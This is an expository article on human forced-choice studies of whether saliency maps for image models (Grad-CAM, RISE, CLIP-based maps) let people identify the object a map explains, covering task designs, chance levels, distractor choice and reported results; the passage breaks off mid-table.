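# Forced-choice human studies of whether saliency maps point at the objects they claim to explain

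## What a saliency map claims and how a matching study tests it

A saliency map, or heatmap, gives each location in a picture a number for its claimed importance to a model's score. The numbers usually appear as colours over the photograph, often with red for high values and blue for low ones. Researchers in explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that studies why models produce their outputs, make these maps because an image model's score does not show what in the picture produced it. A matching study tests whether people can match a map to the object it is meant to explain. Each participant sees a map without the object's name and picks the object from a short list, and researchers measure the share of correct picks.

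Suppose a photograph shows a horse and a dog. A model computes a score for the name "dog", which is called the target, and a saliency method produces a heatmap for that score. Users read the red area as the part of the photograph that drove the score. The same method can also produce a map for the target "horse", or for "sheep", although the photograph has no sheep in it. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) includes maps from five saliency methods for all three targets on one such scene. A user would expect the red area to move from one animal to the other when the target changes, and the sheep map to be mostly empty.

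### How methods compute a map

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, sort saliency methods into two main branches. Backpropagation methods use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Perturbation methods alter the picture and record how the score changes. Attention-based models have led to other kinds of maps, some of which don't use gradients.

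Grad-CAM is a widely used gradient method, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. Such a network turns the picture into a stack of coarse grids, known as feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value in cell $(i,j)$ of grid $k$, and $y^c$ for the score of target $c$. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell and averages it over the $Z$ cells of each grid, which gives the grid a weight:

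$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU function), so that only locations with evidence for the target remain:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the Grad-CAM map has 14 × 14 cells. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. The target affects the calculation only through the weights $\alpha_k^c$. The grids being weighted are the same for "dog" and "horse", so two targets with similar weights get similar maps.

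Attention-based maps come from transformers, networks that cut the picture into patches. At every layer, a transformer computes an attention weight for each pair of patches, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. Many researchers display the weights of a single layer. A method called rollout combines all the layers. It averages the parallel sets of weights within each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for information that skips the layer, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that this calculation doesn't include the target, so rollout gives the same map for a picture whichever object the user asks about. To make the map depend on the target, their method replaces each attention weight with the product of two numbers, the gradient of the target's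 score with respect to that weight and a relevance value traced back from the target, and keeps only the positive products.

Removal of image parts is the most literal way to find out what a score depends on. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, covers the picture with random masks, runs the model on each masked copy and averages the masks with the scores as weights. For a picture $I$, a model score $f$ and $N$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$, the value at pixel $\lambda$ is

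$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies picture and mask pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the share of the picture that an average mask leaves visible. In effect this is the mean score over the copies in which the pixel stayed visible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four masks each leave half the picture visible. Two leave the dog in view and produce "dog" scores of 0.9 and 0.7; the other two hide it and produce 0.1 and 0.3. A pixel on the dog gets (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. A patch of grass that is visible in the 0.9 copy and the 0.1 copy gets 0.5. The grass contributes nothing in this example, and its value is still well above zero, so it is the contrast between locations that carries the information.

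RISE needs no access to the model's internals, but it has to run the model many times. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control beside methods that do use the internals. In one informative case, Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of several sheep in which a standard classifier had also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" fell on the one black sheep.

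### Scoring a picture against a text prompt

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of names and one score for each. A vision-language model accepts any text. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders. One turns the image into a vector $v$, a list of numbers, and the other turns the text into a vector $t$ of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

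$$s(v,t) = \frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, which gives 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0. CLIP's training procedure takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs and raises their cosines while lowering those of the $N^2 - N$ wrong combinations.

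To score the horse–dog photograph for "dog", a user gives the text encoder a prompt, typically "A photo of a dog." Radford and colleagues recommend a full phrase because the training texts are seldom single words and because a bare name can be ambiguous. "Boxer", for example, may be a breed of dog or an athlete. To classify an image, the user compares the cosines for several prompts and picks the highest. A saliency method needs only one prompt, whose cosine it treats as the score to explain, using the kinds of calculation described above.

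Every text has a vector, and therefore a cosine similarity with every picture. The prompt "A photo of a sheep." gets a score even against the photograph of the horse and dog, and a gradient method will turn that score into a map that gives no indication that the photograph contains no sheep.

### The same map for different names

Many saliency maps change less with the target than users suppose. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, gives nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Chefer and colleagues make the broader claim that many methods in use produce, in practice, the same map for any class, even when the image contains several objects. Bilgiç and colleagues report that maps for vision-language models can highlight a dog when the prompt names a cat, and that standard methods also produce highlights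 for "sheep" in their scene of a horse and a dog. They attribute this to overlap between the text vectors of different names.

If a saliency method always highlights the most conspicuous thing in view, nobody would notice that it ignores the prompt when a dog is the only object in the photograph, because its map for "dog" will look excellent. The error can show only when the photograph contains a second object or the prompt names something absent. Even then, looking at a few maps is a poor safeguard, because the person checking usually knows the target and looks for it.

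### Forced choice

Matching studies hide the target and make the participant choose. The procedure comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation, which Gustav Fechner founded in the nineteenth century. To find out how faint a light a person can see, an experimenter shows it at random in the top or bottom half of a display and asks which half it was in. The person must pick one even when unsure, because people differ in how sure they want to be before they report seeing anything. If asked whether there was a light at all, a cautious observer may truthfully answer "no" every time, yet still choose the correct half far more often than chance.

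The chance level in that experiment is 50%. With $m$ equally likely options, guessing is correct $1/m$ of the time on average, so the experimenter knows in advance what score to expect if the maps give participants no information. A score of 50% is no better than guessing with two options, but well above it with three. The question "Does this heatmap look right to you?" has no such baseline. If 70% of participants say yes, some may be responding to good maps and others may be being polite, and the experimenter can't tell from that figure how much each contributes.

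Selvaraju and colleagues used a two-option version for Grad-CAM, and Bilgiç and colleagues later used three options. In a three-option trial on the horse–dog photograph, the researchers would score the photograph against the prompt for "dog" and compute a heatmap from the score. The participant would see the heatmap but not the prompt, and answer the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" by choosing "horse", "dog" or "None of them". They would then rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and confirm. After confirming, they would see the target and rate, again from 1 to 5, how well the heatmap works for understanding the correct answer.

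The correct-answer rate depends only on which option the participant picks. "Dog" scores 1, and the two wrong options, the distractors, score 0. If the researchers had made the map for "sheep", this would be an absent-object trial, and "None of them" would score 1. "None of them" means that the map points at neither animal, unlike the "I don't know" that forced choice rules out, though some participants will probably still use it to avoid choosing between the animals.

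The trial can detect a method that highlights the dog whatever the prompt. Such a method produces the same map for "dog", "horse" and "sheep", so an attentive participant answers "dog" each time. If the three targets come up equally often, one answer in three is correct, which is the chance level. On photographs that contain only a dog, with "dog" always the target, the same method and participant would score 100%. A somewhat better method, which separates the horse from the dog but puts its sheep map on the horse, would score two in three.

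### Identifiability, plausibility and faithfulness

The correct-answer rate in a matching study directly measures identifiability, or how well people can tell from the map which target it is for. If nineteen out of twenty participants look at a red blob over the dog's head and chest and pick "dog", the map is highly identifiable. The researchers chose the prompt, so they can mark every answer without knowing how the model arrived at its score.

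Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a person expects to see highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define it as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers commonly measure it by comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people drew, or by asking people directly. Plausibility differs from identifiability when, for example, a map covers the horse and the dog equally. Someone who knows that the target is "horse" sees the horse in red and may well accept the map; Zhao and colleagues found that people agree more readily with maps that spill over the object's edges than with maps that cover too little of it. But the map doesn't help someone who has to choose between "horse" and "dog". The rating that participants give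 after the screen reveals the target is closer to plausibility than to identifiability, since by then they know what the map should highlight.

Faithfulness is how accurately the map reports what the model's score depends on. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to detect cows by the grass around them. A faithful "cow" map for that model would show the pasture in red and the animal in blue, even if that looks odd. Checking faithfulness requires evidence about the model, such as how far the score falls when somebody covers the grass, and participants looking at heatmaps do not provide it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on text explanations from vision-language models, reports that several researchers consider faithfulness difficult to assess in participant studies. Tests on the model itself have not been conclusive either. For language models, the subject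 of much recent work, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can change between tasks or models.

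## Choosing the question participants answer

In the horse–dog trial, participants decided which animal a heatmap favoured. Other studies have used the same kind of map for different tasks, such as picking the most convincing of four maps or drawing a box around the object that a map marks. A method can do well on one task and badly on another, so a correct-answer rate means little unless the reader knows what participants had to do to answer correctly.

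### Naming the category from the visualisation

Scored tasks of this kind go back at least to the class-discrimination study in the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to know whether visualisations for two categories in the same photograph look different. They took photographs containing exactly two labelled categories from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled images, and made a visualisation for each category. Forty-three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at the visualisations and answered "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?"

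The comparison covered Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, Guided Grad-CAM and Deconvolution Grad-CAM, but not the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, which shows soft blobs. The first two trace the score back to individual pixels, producing an image like a pencil sketch of edges and textures. The other two multiply such a sketch, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, so the sketch fades wherever the Grad-CAM values are low. In a good Guided Grad-CAM image for "cat", a worker would see stripes and pointed ears, and little of the dog next to the cat.

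The study applied four methods to 90 image-category pairs and collected nine answers for each of the 360 visualisations, or 810 per method. Workers chose the right category in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with Deconvolution and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. The paper also gives 61.23% for Deconvolution Grad-CAM, but Selvaraju and colleagues call Guided Grad-CAM the best of the four, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

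Workers shown Guided Backpropagation maps answered correctly 44.44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly identical maps for the two categories would explain a result of about 50%, but not a lower one. The shortfall may be due to chance, since the 810 answers came from only 90 pairs and 43 people, and a few awkward photographs could pull the average down. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Guided Grad-CAM improved on Guided Backpropagation by 16.79 points, but about a third of that gap lies below chance. Workers using Guided Grad-CAM scored 11.23 points above guessing, a modest result for a choice between two objects.

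To answer correctly, a worker has to recognise the target in the sketch and find the other object less prominent. A high rate of correct answers supports the claim that the method separates two objects that are both present. It doesn't show that people could do the same with an ordinary heatmap, where they have to judge from the position of a coloured area instead of a drawing of the object. The question also doesn't test absent objects, since both options are always in the photograph. Bilgiç and colleagues later covered that case with a "None of them" option.

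### Choosing among maps of the same photograph

Researchers can also show participants several maps without class names. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) does this in its main experiment, the distinction task. Participants see a photograph and four heatmaps of it, each for a different class, and pick the one they think belongs to the correct class. The four classes always include the true class, and three or four of them are the classes the model scores highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also pick the map for the class they think the model predicted, which Kim and colleagues call output prediction.

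Participants don't see the class names, because they could otherwise find "cat" from the photograph alone. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues used photographs from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species that most people can't tell apart, as well as ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects. Each study had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk. The Grad-CAM distinction study cost $70 in total, with participants paid $12 an hour, so expense is a weak reason to avoid scored tasks.

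Kim and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, a classifier whose heatmaps are part of its calculation. For each class, BagNet scores the evidence in every small region of the picture and adds up the scores, then predicts the class with the highest sum. The table shows the share of correct picks, separately for photographs that the model classified correctly and incorrectly.

| Photographs and method | Correct class: model right | Correct class: model wrong | Predicted class: model right | Predicted class: model wrong |
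|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

With Grad-CAM on birds, participants did well when the model was right but did hardly better than guessing when it was wrong. On the misclassified birds, they identified the map for the class the model wrongly predicted more than half the time. They seem to have chosen the map for whichever class the model favoured, perhaps because it looked the most coherent. That strategy works only when the model is right, and it doesn't help a user notice the model's mistakes.

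The BagNet results are more surprising, because participants could identify the model's prediction just by finding the map with the most red and the least blue, since BagNet predicts the class with the highest sum. They managed this on about half the correctly classified photographs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look alike to people. A map can therefore follow directly from the model's arithmetic and still be hard for people to distinguish from the maps for other leading classes.

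In their introduction, Kim and colleagues summarize the results of the four-option distinction task as 40% accuracy without naming the condition. The figure fits Grad-CAM on ImageNet without class names, where 51.2% and 30.0% average to 40.6%. It does not describe heatmaps in general, since the accuracies in the table range from 26% to over 70%.

An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects, which makes "the correct class" ambiguous, so Kim and colleagues ran a second version in which they told participants the photograph's true class. Accuracy fell slightly in three of four comparisons. With Grad-CAM, it fell from 51.2% to 49.2% when the model was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. With BagNet, it fell from 38.4% to 34.8% when the model was right but rose from 26.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that a label leads people to favour the map that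 fits the named object most closely, which may not be the map for the correct class. The drop may also be due to chance, because each study had only 50 participants, and their individual accuracies had standard deviations of 18 to 31 points.

A correct answer in the distinction task requires the map of the true class to look more convincing than the maps of three other classes. The task suits the claim that explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It is a poor test of whether a map points at its object, because if all four classes are species of sparrow and every map covers the bird perfectly, participants can only guess. To test whether maps point at their objects, researchers can keep the row of maps but ask which one is for "dog". People may find that easier than the single-map version, because they can compare the maps side by side and notice small differences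 that a user with one map would never see.

### Naming the object from the highlighted pixels

Some researchers hide everything in the photograph except the area where the saliency map has its highest values, and participants say what they see. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) used this task to test a method that divides a picture into nested light and dark shapes. The method estimates each shape's Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's score when that shape is added to a random selection of the others.

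Participants saw a heatmap next to the masked photograph and answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four class names or "Not sure". The photographs came from 150 ImageNet classes, many of them obscure, so the researchers added a plain category to each name, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". Each participant saw 20 photographs, five for each of four methods.

The researchers kept the visible area equal across methods. For MorphoSHAP, they revealed the single most important shape. For Grad-CAM and for ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, two other methods that estimate Shapley values for regions of the picture, they revealed the pixels with the highest values until the visible area equaled that of the shape. Without this control, the method that revealed the most would score best. A map that gave the whole photograph a high value would reveal all of it, and almost everyone would name the object.

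Participants named the object correctly in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. The paper reports 43 participants and 976 trials, but 43 people with 20 photographs each make 860 trials, and an appendix gives 42 participants. Whichever count is right, two percentage points correspond to only four or five answers per method, so the order of Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP is uncertain. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a significant effect of method on accuracy (F = 4.4, p < 0.01) and read it as evidence that MorphoSHAP improves identification. The test shows only that the four methods do not all perform equally. Participants did slightly better with Grad-CAM than with MorphoSHAP, and the effect more likely comes from the ten-point gap between Grad-CAM and PartitionSHAP.

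Participants need to recognise the object from the visible pixels to answer correctly. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that detects cows by the grass around them. A faithful map for "cow" would reveal a patch of pasture, so participants would choose "Not sure" or guess. If a map wrongly put the highest values on the cow's head, nearly all participants would answer correctly. The task also cannot expose a method that ignores the target class if the photograph has one conspicuous object.

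Prabhakaran and colleagues call their task forward simulation, a term that more often refers to predicting the model's output. Their participants instead named the object in the photograph, and the correct answers to these two tasks differ whenever the model is wrong. The accuracies are evidence of how much a viewer can recognise from a small area that the method selects. This is useful if users will see cut-outs, or if a designer wants a short visual summary of a photograph.

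### Matching a map to its scene

In another kind of trial, participants see one scene and one map and say whether they belong together. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did this with a program that had learned to play the video game Ms. Pacman. At each moment the program estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ on the current screen $s$, which is the reward it can expect to collect afterwards. To find out how much an object matters, the researchers paint over it with the background colour, which gives a changed screen $s_o$, and calculate

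$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a).$$

If the value falls when a pellet disappears, $w$ is positive and the pellet counted in favour of the action. A ghost usually has a negative $w$. The object saliency map shows each object in a shade of grey that represents its $w$.

Forty participants watched a five-second clip of the game twice and then saw three saliency map frames, from before, during and after the last decision in the clip. They judged whether the frames came from that clip. In ten of the 20 trials, the frames came from another clip, in which Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so that participants could not answer from Pacman's position alone.

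Because the answer is "match" or "no match", some people's scores will depend on how readily they say "match". Researchers deal with this by counting two things separately. A hit is a "match" answer to a matching pair, and a false alarm is a "match" answer to a non-matching pair. Write $H$ and $F$ for the shares of matching and non-matching trials that received the answer "match". With equal numbers of the two kinds of trial,

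$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}.$$

Someone who always answers "match" has a hit rate of $H = 1$, a false-alarm rate of $F = 1$, and an accuracy of 50%. An eager participant with 80% hits and 58% false alarms has the same 61% accuracy as a cautious one with 42% hits and 20% false alarms. The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate shows whether the maps carried information.

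The average accuracy was 61.0%, which implies that hits exceeded false alarms by 22 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, even though participants had done two training trials. Both the learning effect and the excess of hits are significant according to the reported t-values, but the reported p-values don't match them. For example, t(39) = 3.10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, but the paper reports 0.04.

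Iyer and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.81. They scored each trial by the share of the 40 participants who answered "match", and 0.81 is the probability that a random matching trial has a higher score than a random non-matching one. Pooling the answers partly cancels out individual errors, so this figure describes how well a group can judge the maps. A user normally looks at a map alone, so the 61.0% figure, which describes individual performance, is more relevant to ordinary use.

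To answer correctly, participants must be able to recognise the scene from the map. This may have been quite easy even without the importance values, because the map shows where the pellets and ghosts are. A participant who remembers the layout can match the frames and ignore the shading. The study would be more informative about saliency if it included a condition with the shades shuffled among the objects. As it stands, the result supports the claim that people can link a map to its scene. In a separate task, people who saw the maps did not predict Pacman's next move significantly better than people who saw screenshots.

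The same yes-or-no format works for photographs. Participants could see the horse–dog picture with a heatmap and answer whether the heatmap is for "dog". Researchers would then need to report false alarms on the horse maps as well as hits on the dog maps, because participants who accept any plausible map would otherwise appear to be good at the task.

### Pointing out the detected object

An object detector gives each object it finds in a photograph a class name and a box. In a picture of a crowd, it may produce twenty boxes that are all named "person". Participants cannot tell these boxes apart by choosing from a list of class names, so it makes more sense to ask which person the saliency map is meant to explain.

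*ODAM* (2023) introduced a gradient method that makes a separate map for each detected object, and it includes a user study of whether people can tell which object a map explains. Participants saw a heatmap, drew a box around the object they thought the detector had found, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The photographs came from CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowds with an average of 22.6 objects per image. For each method, ten participants judged 15 images each. Because people draw boxes differently, an assistant who did not know which method had produced the map judged whether each box matched the true one.

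| Method | Correct objects | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.19% | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.79% | 1.54 |
| D-RISE | 60.67% | 2.43 |
| ODAM | 94.00% | 4.62 |
| ODAM with extra training | 94.67% | 4.78 |

Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ explain a class, so they highlight everyone in the crowd whichever person the user asks about. D-RISE, which adapts the random masks of RISE to detectors, does explain individual detections, but according to *ODAM* it performs poorly on a dataset with only one kind of object. The differences are so large that they hardly need a statistical test. Participants also seem to have known when a map was unhelpful, since they gave more than half of their Grad-CAM answers the lowest confidence rating.

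The final row shows the effect of training the detector to keep the maps of different objects apart. Participants got only one more answer right out of 150, while average confidence rose significantly. The training also slightly worsened the maps' scores on tests of faithfulness. *ODAM* points to a trade-off, since a map that keeps strictly to one object leaves out context that a detector may well use.

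Drawing a box demands more than choosing from a list, because participants have to settle on one object and reject all its neighbours. It also means the researchers don't have to decide in advance which neighbours are plausible. However, the task has no exact chance level. Picking one of 22.6 objects at random would succeed about 4% of the time, but crowds differ in size, and people who can't read the map will probably choose whoever is largest or nearest. Someone also has to judge the boxes. A compromise would be to number the people in the photograph and have participants choose a number, which gives each picture a known chance level.

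### Preference ratings and scored answers

In many user studies of saliency maps, participants know the target and say which of several methods' maps they find best, so there is no right answer. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations of object detectors this way. Each participant saw a detected object with its box and class name, and two maps labelled "Robot A" and "Robot B". They rated Robot A's map against Robot B's on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. The researchers treated each rating as a game between two methods and ranked the methods with the Elo system from chess, in which a win over a highly rated opponent counts for more.

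Fifty-two participants gave seven ratings each. Smoothed Guided Backpropagation, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, ranked first for two of the three detectors, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked first for the third. The 364 ratings covered six pairings of methods on three detectors, or about 20 ratings for each combination. The instructions may also have shaped the result. Before they started, participants saw an example map with the comment that its most important pixels highlight the detected object, and another described as "highly noisy". Participants who judged maps by these comments would prefer clean maps that stay on the object, and that preference would not show what the detector used. Padmanabhan and colleagues present the ratings as a measure of preference because they consider trust difficult to measure precisely.

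Preferences and scored answers sometimes agree. In *ODAM*, 40 people ranked maps from four methods by how reasonable they found them. ODAM came first in 53.8% of trials, D-RISE in 35.1% and Grad-CAM in 3.9%. These three methods finished in the same order in the box-drawing task, which used different photographs.

In *MorphoSHAP*, preference and naming accuracy ranked the methods differently. After each naming trial, participants saw the full photograph with its class name and heatmaps from all four methods, and selected the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. Grad-CAM had the lowest of these three shares but the highest naming accuracy. Participants may have chosen it less often because its blurred blobs look worse beside maps with sharp outlines. Similarly, Selvaraju and colleagues found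 Guided Backpropagation more attractive than Deconvolution, but workers identified the category less often with Guided Backpropagation.

Ratings of a single map have another problem, which Kim and colleagues measured with their agreement task. Participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. The explanations made most predictions seem reasonable, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues made the distinction task their main one because the agreement task measures how readily people believe a prediction, not whether explanations help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Comparing several maps also makes people less inclined to accept whatever they see.

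People are not very good at judging their own understanding. Kim and colleagues had participants rate how well they understood the explanation method. The average rating was 3.8 after the task, between "fair" and "good", and it fell to 3.5 once participants learned their scores. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and none wrote that they had expected to do worse.

Researchers can still use ratings to answer a factual question if they have an outside fact to check them against. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers maps from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, for photographs that both had classified correctly, and had them rate which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. Workers favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network, by an average of 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. So Guided Backpropagation helped workers pick out the better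 network even though they could not name the category from its maps. The ratings can't show whether a map points at its object, though, because the workers knew the category in advance.

### Task forms by research question

| Research question | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method separate two objects in the same photograph? | See one map and name its target from the two objects present | Selvaraju and colleagues |
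| Do people also notice when the target is absent? | See one map and choose an object or "None of them" | Bilgiç and colleagues |
| Do maps help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones? | See several unnamed maps of one photograph and pick the one for the correct class | Kim and colleagues |
| Can people recognise the object from the area a method selects? | See only the highlighted pixels, with equal area for each method, and name the object | Prabhakaran and colleagues |
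| Can people link a map to the scene it came from? | See a scene and a map and answer "match" or "no match" | Iyer and colleagues |
| Can people tell which of many similar objects a map explains? | Draw a box around the object, or choose its number | *ODAM* |
| Which maps do people like better? | Know the target and compare or rank maps | Padmanabhan and colleagues |

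## Choosing the images, the maps and the answer options

When participants see one map and name the object it is meant to explain, their accuracy depends on the photograph, the way the map is displayed and the list of answers. If the photograph shows a large dog and a distant ball, participants will probably lean towards "dog" before looking at the map's colours. If "dog" is usually the correct answer, a useless saliency method will get a good score.

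### Photographs with two usable objects

Each photograph needs at least two objects that participants can name. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study of a network that can give one photograph several labels, used such photographs because a map can then highlight the parts that belong to one label or to an alternative.

The objects should also be well separated. If a person is sitting on the horse, a red blob on the saddle fits both answers, and participants will choose whichever object they noticed first. Their choice doesn't depend on the map, but it is correct whenever that object is the target. How much space the objects need depends on the method. In a Grad-CAM map of 14 × 14 cells, each cell is about 7% of the picture's width, and enlarging the map blurs each cell into its neighbours. Two animals less than a cell apart may share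 a blob even if the method separates them as well as its grid allows. Researchers can spot overlap in the data because participants mistake each object for the other, with every method, on the same few photographs.

Differences in size cause a more one-sided error. If the dog fills 40% of the picture and the ball 2%, a small bright spot that lands at random on one of the two will be on the dog 95% of the time. Objects in the centre have a similar advantage. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so participants may expect the answer to be there, and a vague blob around the centre will seem to confirm it. Photographs with one object on each side are better.

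Researchers can check most of this before they make any maps. Zhao and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet-S, which has object outlines for 12,419 validation images in 919 categories. They removed unfamiliar or offensive categories, low-resolution images, and objects that were hard to spot, such as camouflaged animals. They also cropped the images at random and discarded crops in which the object was tiny, oversized or badly cut off. With outlines for both objects, a short program can measure their sizes, the gap between them and their distances from the centre.

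A run with the photograph alone measures whatever bias remains. A separate group sees the same photographs and answer options, but no maps, and guesses which answer is correct. Say 70% choose "dog", 20% "horse" and 10% "None of them". If the target is the dog in 60% of trials, the horse in 20% and an absent object in 20%, this group will be right in

$$0.6\times0.7 + 0.2\times0.2 + 0.2\times0.1 = 48\%$$

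of trials, although the chance level for three options is 33%. A method that scores 50% on these trials has added almost nothing.

Using every photograph equally often with each target fixes this. The same group then scores (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3, or 33%, and would score the same with any other preferences, because the correct answer changes while the photograph stays the same. Participants who can't read a map will still tend to say "dog", however, so a poor method will seem to do well on dog maps and badly on horse maps. The image-only run is therefore worth doing even in a balanced study, because it shows how much of that pattern comes from the photograph.

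### Related and unrelated distractors

In the horse–dog photograph, the natural distractor for "dog" is "horse". Adding the names of things that aren't in the picture barely makes the question harder. A list of "horse", "dog", "teapot" and "aeroplane" has a nominal chance level of 25%, but anyone who looks at the photograph can rule out the last two, so a guess between the others is right half the time. A score of 55% would look like more than twice chance but be barely above the real chance level of 50%. The image-only run helps identify such options, because hardly anyone picks them.

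With a vision-language model, the similarity in meaning between names also matters. Bilgiç and colleagues computed the cosine between the text vectors of every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The average was 0.59 and the lowest 0.10, so no two names were fully independent. They also found that maps for a name whose object was absent lit up more when the name was closer to that of an object in the picture. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.35 for five saliency methods, so similarity accounts for only about 3% to 12% of the variation. Related names make a trial harder on average, but unrelated names can also produce misleading maps. In a photograph of a giraffe and a zebra, standard methods produced highlights for "bird".

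It makes sense to include both related pairs, such as a horse and a zebra, and unrelated pairs, such as a horse and a car, and to report them separately. A method that succeeds only on unrelated pairs may only be separating animals from vehicles. If a method fails on related pairs, researchers should check that participants can tell the two objects apart, since participants who mistake a zebra for a horse can't match a map to it.

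The names must also be mutually exclusive, which "dog" and "animal" are not. The highest cosine similarity between two ImageNet names was exactly 1, presumably because the list contains two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. A name shared by two classes works poorly both as an answer option and as a prompt.

### "None of them" and "Not sure"

Offering "None of them" as an answer makes absent-object trials possible, but it brings back some of the problem that forced choice is meant to remove, because participants differ in how weak or scattered a map can be before they decide it points at nothing. A strict participant who answers "None of them" to every blurry map will do well on absent-object trials and badly on the rest, so researchers need to report accuracy separately for the two kinds of trial. The option has no use in a study without absent-object trials, where it is always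 wrong.

A "Not sure" option changes the score even when the maps and the participants' understanding stay the same. Prabhakaran and colleagues offered one alongside four class names. If two participants each recognise the object in 60% of trials, one who guesses among the four names in the rest will score 60% + 40%/4 = 70% on average, while one who answers "Not sure" will score 60%. Participants will probably choose "Not sure" more often for a method whose maps look messier, which lowers that method's score. A confidence rating after a forced answer collects the same information without affecting the score. Researchers who want to keep the option can count each "Not sure" as a quarter of a correct answer, which gives both participants 70%.

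Absent-object trials can reveal when a method always highlights the most prominent object. The picture stays the same, but the usual answer is now wrong. Trials for a second object would also reveal this, but absent-object trials work even on photographs with only one object.

The wrong answers help to identify the cause. If participants choose "dog" far more often on maps for an absent sheep than in the image-only run, the maps are leading them to choose the dog. If their answers are about the same as in the image-only run, participants are probably getting no information from the maps. Someone should also check each photograph for the supposedly absent object, because dataset labels can omit a sheep in the background.

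### Scale, colour and opacity

Software often divides each map by its own largest value before colouring it, so the strongest location always gets the brightest colour. The following invented values illustrate the effect on a trial where the object is absent.

| Region | "Dog" map, raw | "Sheep" map, raw | "Dog" map, own maximum | "Sheep" map, own maximum | "Sheep" map, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
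| Dog | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Horse | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Grass | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

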